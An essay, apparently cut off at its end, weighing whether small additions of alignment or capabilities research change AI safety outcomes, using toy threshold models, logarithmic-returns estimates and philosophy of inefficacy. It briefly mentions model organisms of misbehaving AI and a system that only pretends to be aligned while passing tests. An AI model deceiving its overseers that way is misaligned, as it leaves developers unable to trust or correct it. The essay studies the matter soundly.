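# Can a little more alignment research change whether advanced AI turns out safe?

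## Two claims about small additions of research

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Alignment research* is work on solving this problem and on checking whether a given system pursues those goals. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes one example, the study of "model organisms". Researchers build toy environments in which a real AI model misbehaves, much as biologists breed fruit flies because they are easy to study. They then examine how readily the misbehaviour arises and which remedies reduce it.

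*Capabilities research* is work that lets AI systems do more, whatever goals they pursue. It includes work on better training algorithms and on methods that let a system finish longer tasks.

A single piece of work can be both alignment research and capabilities research, because alignment research is defined by its aim and capabilities research by its effect. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Some of the researchers who developed RLHF wanted to make models do what humans want, but it also helped turn language models into products that sell.

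A *failing outcome* is a future in which humanity irreversibly loses control to misaligned AI. A *safe outcome* is any other future, including one in which humanity keeps control of AI but uses it very badly.

Many people who worry that advanced AI will turn out unsafe have to decide whether one more researcher, grant or paper matters. Two arguments with nearly the same structure bear on that decision.

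### The two arguments

The first can go by the name of the *futility argument*:

1. A safe outcome requires a large amount of alignment research, far more than the world is on course to do.
2. One addition of alignment research is tiny compared with that shortfall.
3. So one addition is very unlikely to turn a failing outcome into a safe one.
4. An addition that is very unlikely to do that has a value close to nothing.
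5. So the value of one addition of alignment research is close to nothing.

Its counterpart is the *harmlessness argument*:

1. Safe outcomes have slack. Where alignment succeeds, it succeeds with room to spare, and dangerous AI could arrive somewhat sooner without changing the result.
2. One addition of capabilities research is tiny compared with that slack.
3. So one addition is very unlikely to turn a safe outcome into a failing one.
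4. An addition that is very unlikely to do that does harm close to nothing.
5. So the harm of one addition of capabilities research is close to nothing.

In both arguments, line 4 is the step from "very unlikely" to "close to nothing". Anyone who accepts that step for alignment research has no obvious reason to reject it for capabilities research.

The opening premises, however, are factual claims about how far the world is from the threshold between success and failure. *Senses of Alignment By Default*, an essay on what people mean when they expect alignment to happen by itself, puts the futility premise as a conditional: "If alignment requires heroic effort, modest interventions will fail." Whether alignment does require heroic effort is an open question. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that AI companies'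 alignment plans might work. According to the summary in Reed (2026), he also thinks that compelling evidence for them is missing. If a specialist cannot tell whether the current plans are enough, nobody is in a good position to claim with much confidence that they fall far short or are much more than enough.

The two opening premises also cannot both describe the same future. If the shortfall is enormous, a little extra capabilities research cannot ruin a safe outcome, because there was never going to be one. It can only bring the disaster forward, which is bad for everyone who loses those months. Someone certain of an enormous shortfall therefore already has grounds for most of the harmlessness argument. Similarly, someone certain that there will be more than enough safety work has to concede that extra alignment research is wasted. Small additions can change the outcome only in futures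 between these extremes, where the amount of work people do is close to the amount safety requires.

### Who has made them

Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes long explanations of his giving, has made a claim close to the futility argument. In a 2024 comment on Manifund, a site where projects ask for funding, he called technical alignment research "unlikely to solve alignment in time" and less neglected than public advocacy, which he preferred to fund. He was more pessimistic a year later in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025). He did not expect alignment researchers to work out how to prevent extinction, and he saw no way to significantly improve the odds, even through the campaign he donates to for a pause in AI development.

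In the same post, Dickens put the chance of doom at around 50%. This is compatible with the claim that nobody can change that chance, because a person can think an outcome is already settled without knowing what it is. Dickens expects that if humanity survives, it will be by luck, for example because alignment turns out to be easy or superintelligence turns out to be decades away.

Dickens's comment also does not make the full argument. He was discussing the whole field's prospects and ranking the field below something else, and he did not write that one more alignment researcher is worth nothing.

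The usual reference for the harmlessness argument is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), which defends his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020 against critics who said it sped up AI. Christiano argues that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress". His reasons are that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, that they are not trying to accelerate it, and that extra people working at the same time add less and less. He also argues that RLHF was increasingly "overdetermined", meaning that others would have developed it anyway.

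Three weeks later, Conjecture, an AI safety company, quoted this passage in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) under the heading "Dangerous argument 1". Conjecture objected that small accelerations compound, and that they add up if every alignment researcher reasons the same way.

Christiano argues that the addition is small compared with everything else that advances AI, and that most of the addition would have happened anyway. Unlike the numbered version, his argument does not rely on slack. It supports line 2 of the harmlessness argument but does not address line 1.

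### Three meanings of "makes no difference"

Much of the trouble with both arguments comes from the phrase "makes no difference", which can mean any of these:

- The addition is not *decisive*: the outcome would have been the same without it.
- The addition hardly changes the *probability* of a safe outcome.
- The addition hardly changes the *expected value* of the future, which is the change in probability multiplied by what is at stake.

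An example with invented numbers shows how much the two claims can differ. Suppose that a $1 million grant raises the chance of a safe outcome from 40% to 40.0001%, an increase of one in a million. The grant is almost certainly not decisive, and the change in probability is far too small for anyone to detect. But if an unsafe outcome would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive, the grant would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125 each, which few charities could match.

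If the increase is instead one in a trillion, the expected gain drops to less than a hundredth of a life, and "negligible" becomes the right word. Lines 1 to 3 of the futility argument fit both cases, because "very unlikely" covers both one in a million and one in a trillion. The same calculation gives an expected loss for a piece of capabilities research that raises the chance of a failing outcome.

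Being decisive and changing the probability are connected by a simple identity:

change in the probability of a safe outcome = (chance that the addition turns failure into safety) − (chance that it turns safety into failure)

For a purely beneficial addition, the second term is zero, so the change in probability equals the chance of being decisive. For RLHF, both terms could be above zero, because the research might prevent disaster in some futures by making models easier to steer and cause it in others by hastening dangerous systems. In that case, anyone who considers only one term will miscalculate the change and may get its sign wrong.

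### Marginal and average value

The *marginal value* of alignment research is the difference that one more unit of effort makes, given all the effort that people will make anyway. Its *average value* is the total difference that the field makes, divided by the number of units. If V(n) is the probability of a safe outcome with n alignment researchers, then:

average value = [V(n) − V(0)] / n

marginal value = V(n + 1) − V(n)

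If 300 researchers together raise the chance of a safe outcome from 40% to 43%, they add an average of 0.01 percentage points each. The 301st researcher could add much less than that if the first 300 took all the promising problems, or much more if the field has only just become large enough to attempt something that works.

Funders need the marginal figure. *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, a 2025 review that Dickens worked on for the research group Rethink Priorities, covers 34 areas of work and 77 organisations and looks for where "the next dollar or FTE most reduces risk". (An FTE, or full-time equivalent, is one person's full-time work.) His Manifund comment is instead about the total. Suppose the field has a 10% chance of success even with one extra researcher. That researcher can be decisive only in futures where the field succeeds, so the chance of being decisive is at most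 10%. This limit is so loose that the marginal value could still be enormous or nil.

Averages and margins do constrain each other in one respect. If researchers join one at a time, the field's total effect is exactly the sum of the steps:

V(n) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(n) − V(n − 1)]

So if the field as a whole matters, at least some of the steps must matter, though the last one doesn't have to. If it takes ten people to push a stalled bus up a hill and twelve are pushing, any one of them can walk away and the bus will still reach the top. Its arrival is *overdetermined*, meaning that small changes in effort wouldn't change it. But if three of them walk away, each reasoning that one person makes no difference, the bus won't reach the top.

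This is the basis of Conjecture's second objection to Christiano, that a hundred alignment researchers who each excuse a small acceleration can together produce a large one. The same objection applies to claims that a single contribution is futile, because if a hundred donors each decide that one grant to alignment research is pointless, the field loses a hundred grants.

### Two senses of "small"

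An addition can be small as a number of people or dollars, or small as a share of the field it joins. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, estimated that at least 100,000 people were doing machine learning research, about 300 for every researcher working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work). That implies roughly 300 safety researchers. A hundred more people would have enlarged the safety field by a third and the wider field by a tenth of one percent. These figures are rough and now old, and they exaggerate the gap because much machine learning research has little to do with building AGI.

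The same confusion arises over money. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that ChatGPT, which OpenAI built with the help of RLHF, had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano found this totally unreasonable, but much of their disagreement was about how large total investment in AI was. The critic put it at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, which made $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said that in that case he was probably happy to agree. He still thought that such an increase would bring AGI forward by only a week or two.

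Neither sense quite fits the two arguments. Line 2 of the futility argument compares the addition with the shortfall. If safety needed the work of 30,000 researchers and the field had 300, a hundred newcomers would equal a third of the existing field but only about 0.3% of the shortfall.

### Why the two claims conflict

People use the futility argument against funding alignment research, and the harmlessness argument to excuse alignment research that also speeds up AI. Together, the two would make a strange defence of a project like RLHF, because they imply that its alignment benefit and its acceleration of AI are both too small to count, so it hardly matters whether anyone does the work.

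In practice, people tend to accept one of these claims and reject the other. On Manifund, Dickens also commented on a project about how AI accelerates AI research. He guessed that it would raise the risk of extinction, because a better explanation of this acceleration would "(marginally)" make people want to do more of it. He objected to one small project's contribution to acceleration, yet did not find the whole field of alignment research promising enough to fund. A decent reply is that a donor can turn down a harmful project knowing only that its effect is negative, however slight, but has to believe that a useful project beats the alternatives before funding it. That reply is about how to choose between small effects, though, and it assumes that they are not zero.

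The opposite pairing has the same difficulty. Christiano's critic in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* complained that people who worked on RLHF had said it might well not have happened without them, which is hard to reconcile with the defence that others would have done it anyway. If others would have developed RLHF a year later, then both the acceleration caused by the early work and any good it did for alignment should be counted for only that year. Christiano partly accepts this. The argument against the value of his work that he finds most compelling is that much of the follow-up research on RLHF could have waited until larger models made it practical.

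Anyone who treats the two claims differently therefore needs a reason, and there are four candidates. First, alignment research is a much smaller field, so one more person is a larger share of it. Second, the world may be close to the point where extra capabilities research would cause failure and far from the point where extra alignment research would prevent it, or the reverse. Third, capabilities may advance through many small improvements, while alignment may depend on a few ideas that no number of small contributions can replace. Fourth, advances in capabilities may lead to further advances, because more capable systems attract investment and help to build their successors. The effect of a small addition to capabilities research could then grow, while the effect of a small addition to alignment research stayed the same.

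## A race between two thresholds

A toy model from online discussions about which alignment research to publish shows how much difference it makes that alignment research is the smaller field. The model has three quantities:

- C is the amount of capabilities research it takes to build dangerous AI.
- A is the amount of alignment research it takes to make that AI safe.
- R is the number of units of alignment research the world produces for each unit of capabilities research.

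A unit can be any fixed amount of work, such as one researcher's work for a year. The model assumes that units from separate projects add up to one total. Dangerous AI arrives once the world has done C units of capabilities research, and by then the world has done RC units of alignment research. The outcome is safe if A is no larger than RC, and unsafe otherwise.

A is far above RC according to the futility argument and far below it according to the harmlessness argument. One paper can change the outcome only if A is very close to RC.

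*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a similar model, taken from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Each AI developer has a capability frontier (the most capable AI it has built so far) and a safety range (the most capable AI it could build safely), and its AI is safe if and only if the safety range is above the frontier. In Carlsmith's version, safety must stay ahead throughout, whereas in the toy model it only has to be ahead when dangerous AI arrives. Both models treat safety as either a success or a failure, unlike *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), in which safety knowledge gradually scales down the risk of catastrophe.

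### What one paper changes

Suppose that a paper adds *a* units of alignment research and *c* units of capabilities research. The rest of the world now has to do only C − c units of capabilities research before dangerous AI arrives, and alongside them it does R(C − c) units of alignment research. With the paper's own contribution, the total is:

alignment research on arrival = R(C − c) + a = RC + a − Rc

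So the paper adds *a* units directly and costs Rc units by making dangerous AI arrive sooner, before other people have done the alignment research they would otherwise have done. Without the paper, the outcome is safe for any A up to RC. With it, the outcome is safe for any A up to RC + a − Rc. The paper helps only if *a* is larger than Rc, which gives a rule for what to publish:

publish if a/c > R

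For a small paper, the size of the effect is:

change in the probability of a safe outcome ≈ f(RC) × (a − Rc)

The term f(RC) is the probability density of A at RC, or the chance, per unit of research, that the alignment threshold equals the amount of alignment research the world completes. It measures how likely a close race is. It affects how much a paper matters, but not whether the paper helps or harms. Two people who agree about R should therefore publish the same papers, even if one thinks the world will probably fail and the other thinks it will probably succeed.

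### A worked example

Let C be 100,000 units and R be 0.01, so that the world does 1,000 units of alignment research before dangerous AI arrives. Nobody knows A. Suppose its distribution is *log-uniform* between 100 and 10,000, meaning that ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely. A is then as likely to be between 100 and 1,000 as between 1,000 and 10,000, so the chance of a safe outcome is 50%.

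The density of A at 1,000 is 1/(1,000 × ln 100), or about 0.000217 per unit, where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives the following effects:

| Addition | Change in the chance of a safe outcome |
| --- | --- |
| One unit of alignment research | +0.022 percentage points |
| One unit of capabilities research | −0.0002 percentage points |
| 1% more alignment research (10 units) | +0.22 percentage points |
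| 1% more capabilities research (1,000 units) | −0.22 percentage points |

Adding 1% to alignment research does as much good as adding 1% to capabilities research does harm, even though one alignment researcher does a hundred times as much good as one capabilities researcher does harm. This is because if outsiders supply 1% of the capabilities research, the rest of the world stops 1% earlier and does 1% less alignment research. The two effects are equal for any smooth distribution of A, since the distribution only determines how large they both are.

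The size of the fields is therefore a good reason to treat the two claims differently only when the question is about one researcher rather than one percent. Even then, the difference is a factor of 1/R, which is large but finite, and about 300 by the rough headcounts from 2023. In the example, a company that hires ten alignment researchers and a thousand capabilities researchers leaves the odds unchanged.

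The publication rule is surprisingly lenient because the world's capabilities research includes a lot of work with no alignment content, such as designing better chips. In the example, a paper with one unit of alignment research can contain up to 100 units of capabilities research before it does harm. With 20 units of capabilities research, it still raises the chance of a safe outcome by 0.017 points.

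*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) is stricter. It advises safety researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and to measure how far a method advances its safety goal. More cautious researchers can also check that the gain is roughly independent of general capabilities. One of its examples is anomaly detection, in which a system learns to notice unusual inputs. Researchers can improve this without making the system much more capable. In the toy model, this amounts to keeping *c* close to zero. That is far more than the rule requires, but nobody can measure *a* and *c* in the model's units. A better score on a test of anomaly detection doesn't show what share of A the researcher has supplied, so a wide safety margin is reasonable.

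A paper that hardly anyone reads contributes very little to alignment, even if its *c* is also tiny. Having few readers improves the ratio only if most of them will use the paper for safety. This is a problem for some alignment researchers who rely on a different defence, that *c* must be tiny because hardly anyone reads their papers.

### Logarithmic returns

The log-uniform distribution was a choice, and it determines how quickly extra alignment research loses its value. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, had already made the same choice for one-off problems in general, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He assumes that a problem has a difficulty D, such that D units of resources solve it completely and anything less doesn't solve it at all. If nobody knows D even to the nearest order of magnitude, he suggests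 spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, from the lowest plausible difficulty *x* to the highest plausible difficulty *y*. After *z* units of resources:

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

chance that one more unit brings success = 1 / (z × ln(y/x))

With *x* at 100, *y* at 10,000 and *z* at 1,000, these formulas give 50% and 0.022 percentage points, the same numbers as in the example. The returns are *logarithmic*, which means that every doubling of resources adds the same amount to the chance of success. In the example a doubling adds 15 points, so the chance rises from 50% with 1,000 units to 65% with 2,000 and 80% with 4,000. One more unit adds five times as much to the chance when the world does 200 units as when it does 1,000.

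Cotton-Barratt suggests that, to count as ignorance, an estimate should put no more than 30% of the probability on any tenfold range of difficulties. The example assumes too much certainty to meet that standard, since it puts 50% on the range from 100 to 1,000. If A could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000, each tenfold range would get 25%, and one more unit of alignment research would add 0.011 points instead of 0.022. Being much less sure about A only halves the value of a unit, because the formula uses the logarithm of the range's width.

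This is a problem for the futility argument. Suppose someone's best guess for A is 10,000, ten times what the world will do. If they were certain of that guess, they would be right to conclude that one more unit is worthless. But if they think they could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, with a log-uniform distribution across that range, the chance of a safe outcome is 25%, and one more unit still adds 0.011 percentage points.

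Past failure can also make further research more valuable. Suppose the world has already done 300 units of alignment research and everyone can see that they weren't enough. This rules out the easiest futures, and the chance of a safe outcome in the example falls from 50% to 34%. But the value of one more unit rises from 0.022 to 0.029 points, because the same total probability now covers a narrower range of difficulties.

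The Global Priorities Project essay also considers replacing the log-uniform distribution with a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit on difficulty. With that distribution too, the value of one more unit falls in proportion to 1/z. The essay describes two cases where returns aren't logarithmic. If a problem includes a large and predictable chore, no amount of work smaller than the chore can solve it. If there is a slow but certain method, the probability of solving the problem jumps once the work reaches the amount that method requires. Either case could apply to alignment. For example, if a safe outcome requires thorough testing of every advanced system, and this alone takes 2,000 units, then going from 500 units to 1,000 doesn't make a safe outcome more likely.

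A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* points out that when COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing a vaccine, but going from $1 million to $2 million was obviously never going to vaccinate billions of people. The commenter calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting assumption to drop when something better is available.

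The post uses the assumption to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people think. Its baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources, compared with 15% in the example. If a problem were ten times less tractable than that, a thousandfold increase in resources would add only a 10% chance of success. Anyone who thinks alignment is this hard would have to believe that 1,000 times as much alignment research would probably still fail. Even then, one more unit of research on top of 1,000 would have about a one in 70,000 chance of being decisive.

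The post makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to approach, such as teleportation. One commenter suggested that alignment might be one of them, citing a report that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, saw no promising way to approach the core problem. This seems to me the most serious objection to logarithmic returns here, but it requires a claim about the structure of the problem, not just the size of the shortfall.

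So far, the logarithm has come from ignorance about one threshold. Cotton-Barratt argues that whole research fields also show roughly logarithmic returns in hindsight, because they contain many problems of very different difficulty. If returns are logarithmic, exponentially growing resources produce steady progress. New drugs in the United States roughly fit this pattern, since spending grew exponentially while the number of approvals per year did not keep pace.

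He adds that the drug figures may have other causes, and that returns may be higher than logarithmic when a field is new. If alignment research is still new, the logarithmic assumption could understate how much extra people contribute.

Unlike most research problems, alignment has a deadline. Cotton-Barratt usually assumes that extra research brings a solution sooner. For fusion, he assumes annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times as much, and he estimates that an extra dollar yields about $22. Fusion would still be useful if it arrived late, but in the toy model an alignment solution that arrives after dangerous AI is worth nothing. Extra work therefore matters only in futures where the solution would otherwise have come slightly too late.

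### Which ratio a paper has to beat

The model treats R as constant, but the share of alignment research could change as dangerous AI gets closer. When a paper makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, the world loses the alignment research it would have done at the end of the period. The R in the publication rule is therefore the ratio in that last stretch, which can be quite different from the average over the whole period.

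Suppose that the world still does 1,000 units of alignment research in total, but that the ratio rises to 0.05 near the end because companies put more people on safety. An extra 1% of capabilities research then means 50 fewer units of alignment research instead of 10, which lowers the chance of a safe outcome by about 1.1 points. An extra 1% of alignment research still raises it by only 0.22 points, so a small acceleration of capabilities now matters more than a proportional increase in alignment research. If companies instead neglect safety in a final sprint, the ratio falls and the extra alignment research matters more.

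Speed alone makes no difference in the model, because if both fields work twice as fast, the world still does the same amount of alignment research before dangerous AI arrives. *Against racing to AGI* gives two reasons to doubt that a race would be neutral: safety researchers would have less time to study AI at each level of capability, and competition would draw people away from safety research. Both effects would leave less useful alignment research for each unit of capabilities research.

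R should also include a researcher's own future work. Suppose someone's results are usually so good for alignment that including their future work raises the world's ratio from 0.010 to 0.012. If they then get a result with a ratio of 0.011, publishing it does harm even though it beats everyone else's average, because it leaves them less time to do better work.

The rule also assumes that everyone else carries on as before. Cotton-Barratt makes the same assumption about money, which he calls "unresponsive funding", and notes that it can fail in either direction. New work can attract other funders by showing that an area is worthwhile, or it can lead them to give less because the best opportunities have gone. A paper on alignment can do harm by reducing other people's work, even if it adds nothing to capabilities. Suppose it makes AI systems behave well in every test but does nothing about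 a system that is only pretending. If developers mistake this for a full solution, they may stop looking for one. In the example, a 0.1% drop in everyone else's alignment research cancels one unit of progress.

Some people prefer a rule that compares fractions of the remaining work. Under this rule, a paper should supply a larger fraction of the alignment research that safety needs than of the capabilities research that dangerous AI needs:

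a/A > c/C, or equivalently a/c > A/C

If all research met this condition, alignment would reach its threshold first. For a single paper, the two rules can give different results. If A is 3,000, while C is still 100,000 and R is still 0.01, a paper with 2 units of alignment research and 100 of capabilities research has a ratio of 0.02, which is above R but below A/C (0.03).

If those estimates were exactly right, the world would be about 2,000 units short with or without the paper, so the paper wouldn't matter. It matters only if an error in the estimates makes the race close. If A is actually about 1,000, then A/C is 0.01 and the paper satisfies both rules. If instead R is about 0.03, the paper fails both. At the threshold, A equals RC, so A/C equals R and the two rules are the same. The practical disagreement is about whether a close race would come from alignment being easier than expected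 or from the world doing more alignment research.

### When progress depends on luck

Another objection is that research doesn't advance at a fixed ratio. Some years bring more alignment progress than expected and others less, so the world's path is closer to a random walk with a trend. On this view, if the trend leads to failure, the world needs good luck to avoid it, and even a paper with exactly the average ratio does harm because it uses up one of the chances to get lucky.

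The objection is correct, and an example shows how much it changes. Suppose A is known to be 1,200, and the world will do 1,000 units of alignment research on average, with a standard deviation of 100. If the total is normally distributed, the chance of reaching 1,200 is 2.28%. Now someone publishes results containing 10 units of alignment research and 1,000 of capabilities research, the same ratio as the world's research. The expected total stays at 1,000, but 1% of the remaining random steps are gone. This lowers the standard deviation to 99.5 and the chance of success to 2.22%.

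The batch would need about 11 units of alignment research, instead of 10, to break even. In this version, the break-even point for any small contribution is halfway between R and A/C, which here is 0.011. So average work on a failing trend does harm, but work far enough above average still helps.

The harm also depends on being confident that the trend leads to failure. If A is log-uniform between 100 and 10,000, as in the original example, the same batch raises the chance of a safe outcome by about 0.001 points. Its effects in futures where the world needs good luck to succeed roughly cancel its effects in futures where the world only needs to avoid bad luck.

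An extreme pessimist might expect nothing from alignment research and hope only for an outside rescue, such as a worldwide halt to AI development. If each year brings some chance of rescue, any work that speeds up AI does harm, however much alignment research comes with it. Waiting doesn't make other kinds of luck more likely. For example, whether alignment turns out to be easy, as Dickens suggests it might, is a fact about A that doesn't change with time.

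## From "unlikely to be decisive" to "negligible"

The futility argument and the harmlessness argument both rely on line 4, the step from "very unlikely" to "close to nothing". Moral philosophers know this step from the *inefficacy problem*, in which large groups often cause or prevent serious harm although no single member seems to make any difference. Their usual examples are voters, polluters and people who buy meat, but the reasoning also applies to research.

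The best-known warning against this step is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit calls it a mistake in "moral mathematics" to ignore small chances or small effects when an act could affect very large numbers of people. His claim about small effects is controversial. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts it but finds Parfit's three main arguments for it highly questionable, including the argument that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice.

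Alignment mostly avoids that dispute, at least in the toy model, where the outcome is either safety or failure. If the world would fail with no alignment research and succeed with 1,000 units, one of those units must tip the outcome. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) argues that even pain works like this. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which supposedly raises the current by too little for the victim to feel. The victim says he isn't in pain when every switch is off and that he is when every switch is on. His answer must change at some switch, so at least one switch makes a difference he can feel. This leaves open how likely a given contribution is to matter.

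### Buying a chicken

In Kagan's main example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases therefore have no effect on the farm. But a customer who has no idea how many chickens the shop will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more:

expected effect = 1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The crate size cancels out, so the customer doesn't need to know it. A purchase can have a 96% chance of making no difference and still have an expected effect of one chicken, which is also the average effect per purchase.

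Kagan then corrects a detail. If the shop sells 67 chickens, nobody made a difference, including the customer who bought the 50th, because the next customer would have triggered the same order. If it sells exactly 50, all 50 customers made a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any of them had stayed at home. Similarly, if the world does exactly as much alignment research as safety requires, it would have failed if any one of the researchers had not contributed.

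Kagan allows one exception. Suppose a customer learns from a reliable source that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The 67th purchase won't trigger an order, so its expected harm is zero.

### Slack

Mark Budolfson argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) that real markets are often much closer to this exception. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Anyone who has seen the sales figures knows that one more purchase is very unlikely to trigger the larger print run. If monthly sales follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about 1 in 80 billion, so the expected effect of one more purchase is 0.00000006 shirts.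 A buyer who followed Kagan's reasoning might instead assume a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, which gives an expected effect of one shirt.

Budolfson concludes that the chance of triggering an effect depends somewhat on the number of people involved, but much more on the distance to the nearest tipping point. He thinks the meat industry has similar slack. Some meat goes out of date at every stage between the farm and the shop, and ranchers choose their herd sizes mainly by their land, budget and the price of feed, so a one-cent change in the price of cattle would hardly affect them.

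He adds that buffers matter because they are reliable and don't have to be large. This is relevant to the harmlessness argument, which begins by claiming that safe outcomes have slack. A small margin that everyone can be sure of would protect a safe outcome from one more capabilities paper better than a large margin that is only a guess.

### Close elections and safe seats

Voting shows how much depends on what people know. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, replied to two essays that told utilitarians to ignore very tiny chances. He took an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and gave the expected value of voting for the better candidate as:

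(net benefit to the average American × number of Americans) / 100 million − costs of voting

There were about 230 million Americans at the time, so the first term is 2.3 times the benefit to an average person, which could easily justify an hour of effort.

The chance that one vote is decisive varies enormously with the forecast, though. Suppose 100 million other people vote in a two-candidate election decided by simple majority. The table uses a normal distribution for the better candidate's expected share, except in the last row, where each voter independently has exactly a 51% chance of choosing that candidate.

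| Forecast share for the better candidate | Chance that one vote breaks a tie |
| --- | --- |
| 50%, standard deviation 2 points | 1 in 5 million |
| 52%, standard deviation 2 points | 1 in 8 million |
| 60%, standard deviation 2 points | 1 in 1.3 trillion |
| Exactly 51%, no uncertainty | a decimal point followed by more than 8,000 zeros |

An expected lead of 52% to 48% barely matters if the forecast lead could easily be wrong by four points, but even a lead of 51% to 49% makes voting pointless if the forecast cannot be wrong. Budolfson also compares markets to elections with a known leader, although he grants that voters may not have good enough information for such a model to apply.

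### Which case alignment belongs to

Mösenbacher, in *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?* ("Can consequentialists deal with overdetermination?"), distinguishes periodic thresholds from singular ones. The butcher's thresholds are periodic, so no customer is more than 25 chickens away from one. In the toy model, alignment has a single threshold, A, and the world could end up very far from it. One more unit of research can therefore have an effect close to the average only if people are sufficiently unsure where A is.

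In the original example, where A is log-uniform, the world's 1,000 units raise the chance of a safe outcome from zero to 50%, an average of 0.05 percentage points each. One more unit adds 0.022 points, a bit less than half the average, which puts alignment in Kagan's case.

Alignment would be in Budolfson's case if someone had reliable evidence of a large gap. Suppose researchers knew that A was around 3,000, with a standard deviation of 300, while the world was still going to do 1,000 units. One more unit would have about a 1 in 3 trillion chance of changing the outcome, and line 4 would be correct. This evidence could be proof that safety requires some enormous task or, on the optimistic side, proof that ordinary training reliably gives AI systems the goals their developers intend.

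The evidence would have to be extremely good. If there is even a 10% chance that the estimate of 3,000 is wrong and the log-uniform distribution is right, one more unit has a 1 in 46,000 chance of tipping the outcome, and almost all of that chance comes from the possible mistake. Richard has years of sales figures to rely on, but the world will build its first dangerous AI only once, and specialists such as Irving cannot yet tell whether current plans are enough.

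However, being unsure whether the outcome will be safe doesn't by itself put alignment in Kagan's case. Someone might think that alignment is probably either so easy that 100 units are enough or so hard that 100,000 are too few. If they give each possibility 45% and spread the other 10% log-uniformly between them, the chance of a safe outcome is 48%, but one more unit is only a fifteenth as likely to change the outcome as in the original example. A distribution like this could explain Dickens's position that there is a 50% chance of doom and no good way to change it. But one more unit still has a 1 in 69,000 chance of changing the outcome. For that chance to be negligible, Dickens would need to put almost no probability on the range between 100 and 100,000 units.

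There can also be slack between a piece of research and the AI it is supposed to improve. If developers use only one alignment result in twenty, the average result still keeps 5% of its value. It would be worse if developers were like the ranchers, with competitors and investors determining when they released a system and no small advance in safety ever changing anything. A little more alignment research would then have a negligible effect, as in Budolfson's case, however close the race was. The same is true of a result that another team would certainly have found in time.

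### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, offers a way to reject line 4 that doesn't depend on probabilities. She describes a voter who thinks of her vote as real progress towards electing Clinton, without thinking it will make a difference to the result. Nefsky thinks this voter gets something important right, because an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. In the earlier example, where twelve people push a bus that needs only ten, all twelve help get it up the hill.

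If she is right, an alignment researcher could have a reason to work even in Budolfson's case. A capabilities researcher could also have a reason to stop, because they would be helping to cause a disaster, even though it would have happened anyway.

But Nefsky's view doesn't tell a donor how strong such a reason is. Someone choosing between an alignment grant and a malaria charity needs to compare the strength of the reasons for each, and if that strength is proportional to the expected benefit, the donor has to estimate probabilities again. James Fanciullo's *What is the point of helping?* raises the more basic objection that her account gives problematic results in some cases. It argues that we may therefore never have a reason to help when we can't make a difference, and that if we do have one, it isn't the one she identifies.

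### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Someone could accept all of this arithmetic and still refuse to let tiny probabilities decide what they fund. They would be rejecting *fanaticism*, the view that any guaranteed amount of good is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous good. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum of Hayden Wilkinson's work gives an example. A donor can spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain, or give it to speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of bringing astronomically many happy lives into existence. The research has the higher expected value, but choosing it strikes many people as absurd.

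Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. One problem is that people who reject fanaticism must decline some very attractive trades. Suppose each trade reduces the probability of success by 1% of its current value but multiplies the number of lives saved by ten. Every trade looks good, yet 2,000 of them reduce the probability from 1 to about two in a billion. Anyone who doesn't want to accept such a small chance of success has to refuse one of the trades.

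Wilkinson also argues that avoiding fanaticism means either treating structurally identical choices inconsistently or being absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Avoiding fanaticism can also make the right choice depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which nobody can now affect. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended an argument of this kind against objections by Russell and Goodsell. These arguments don't make the physics donation more appealing, but they show that a simple rule to ignore tiny chances has serious problems.

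How small are the chances in practice? Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, estimates a lower bound for what $1 million can do about extinction risk in general. He assumes that if humanity devoted all its time and resources to surviving the next thousand years, it could raise its chance of doing so by at least one percentage point. He then works out what share of that effort the money could buy:

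- 5 billion people working 2,000 hours a year for 1,000 years do 10¹⁶ hours of work.
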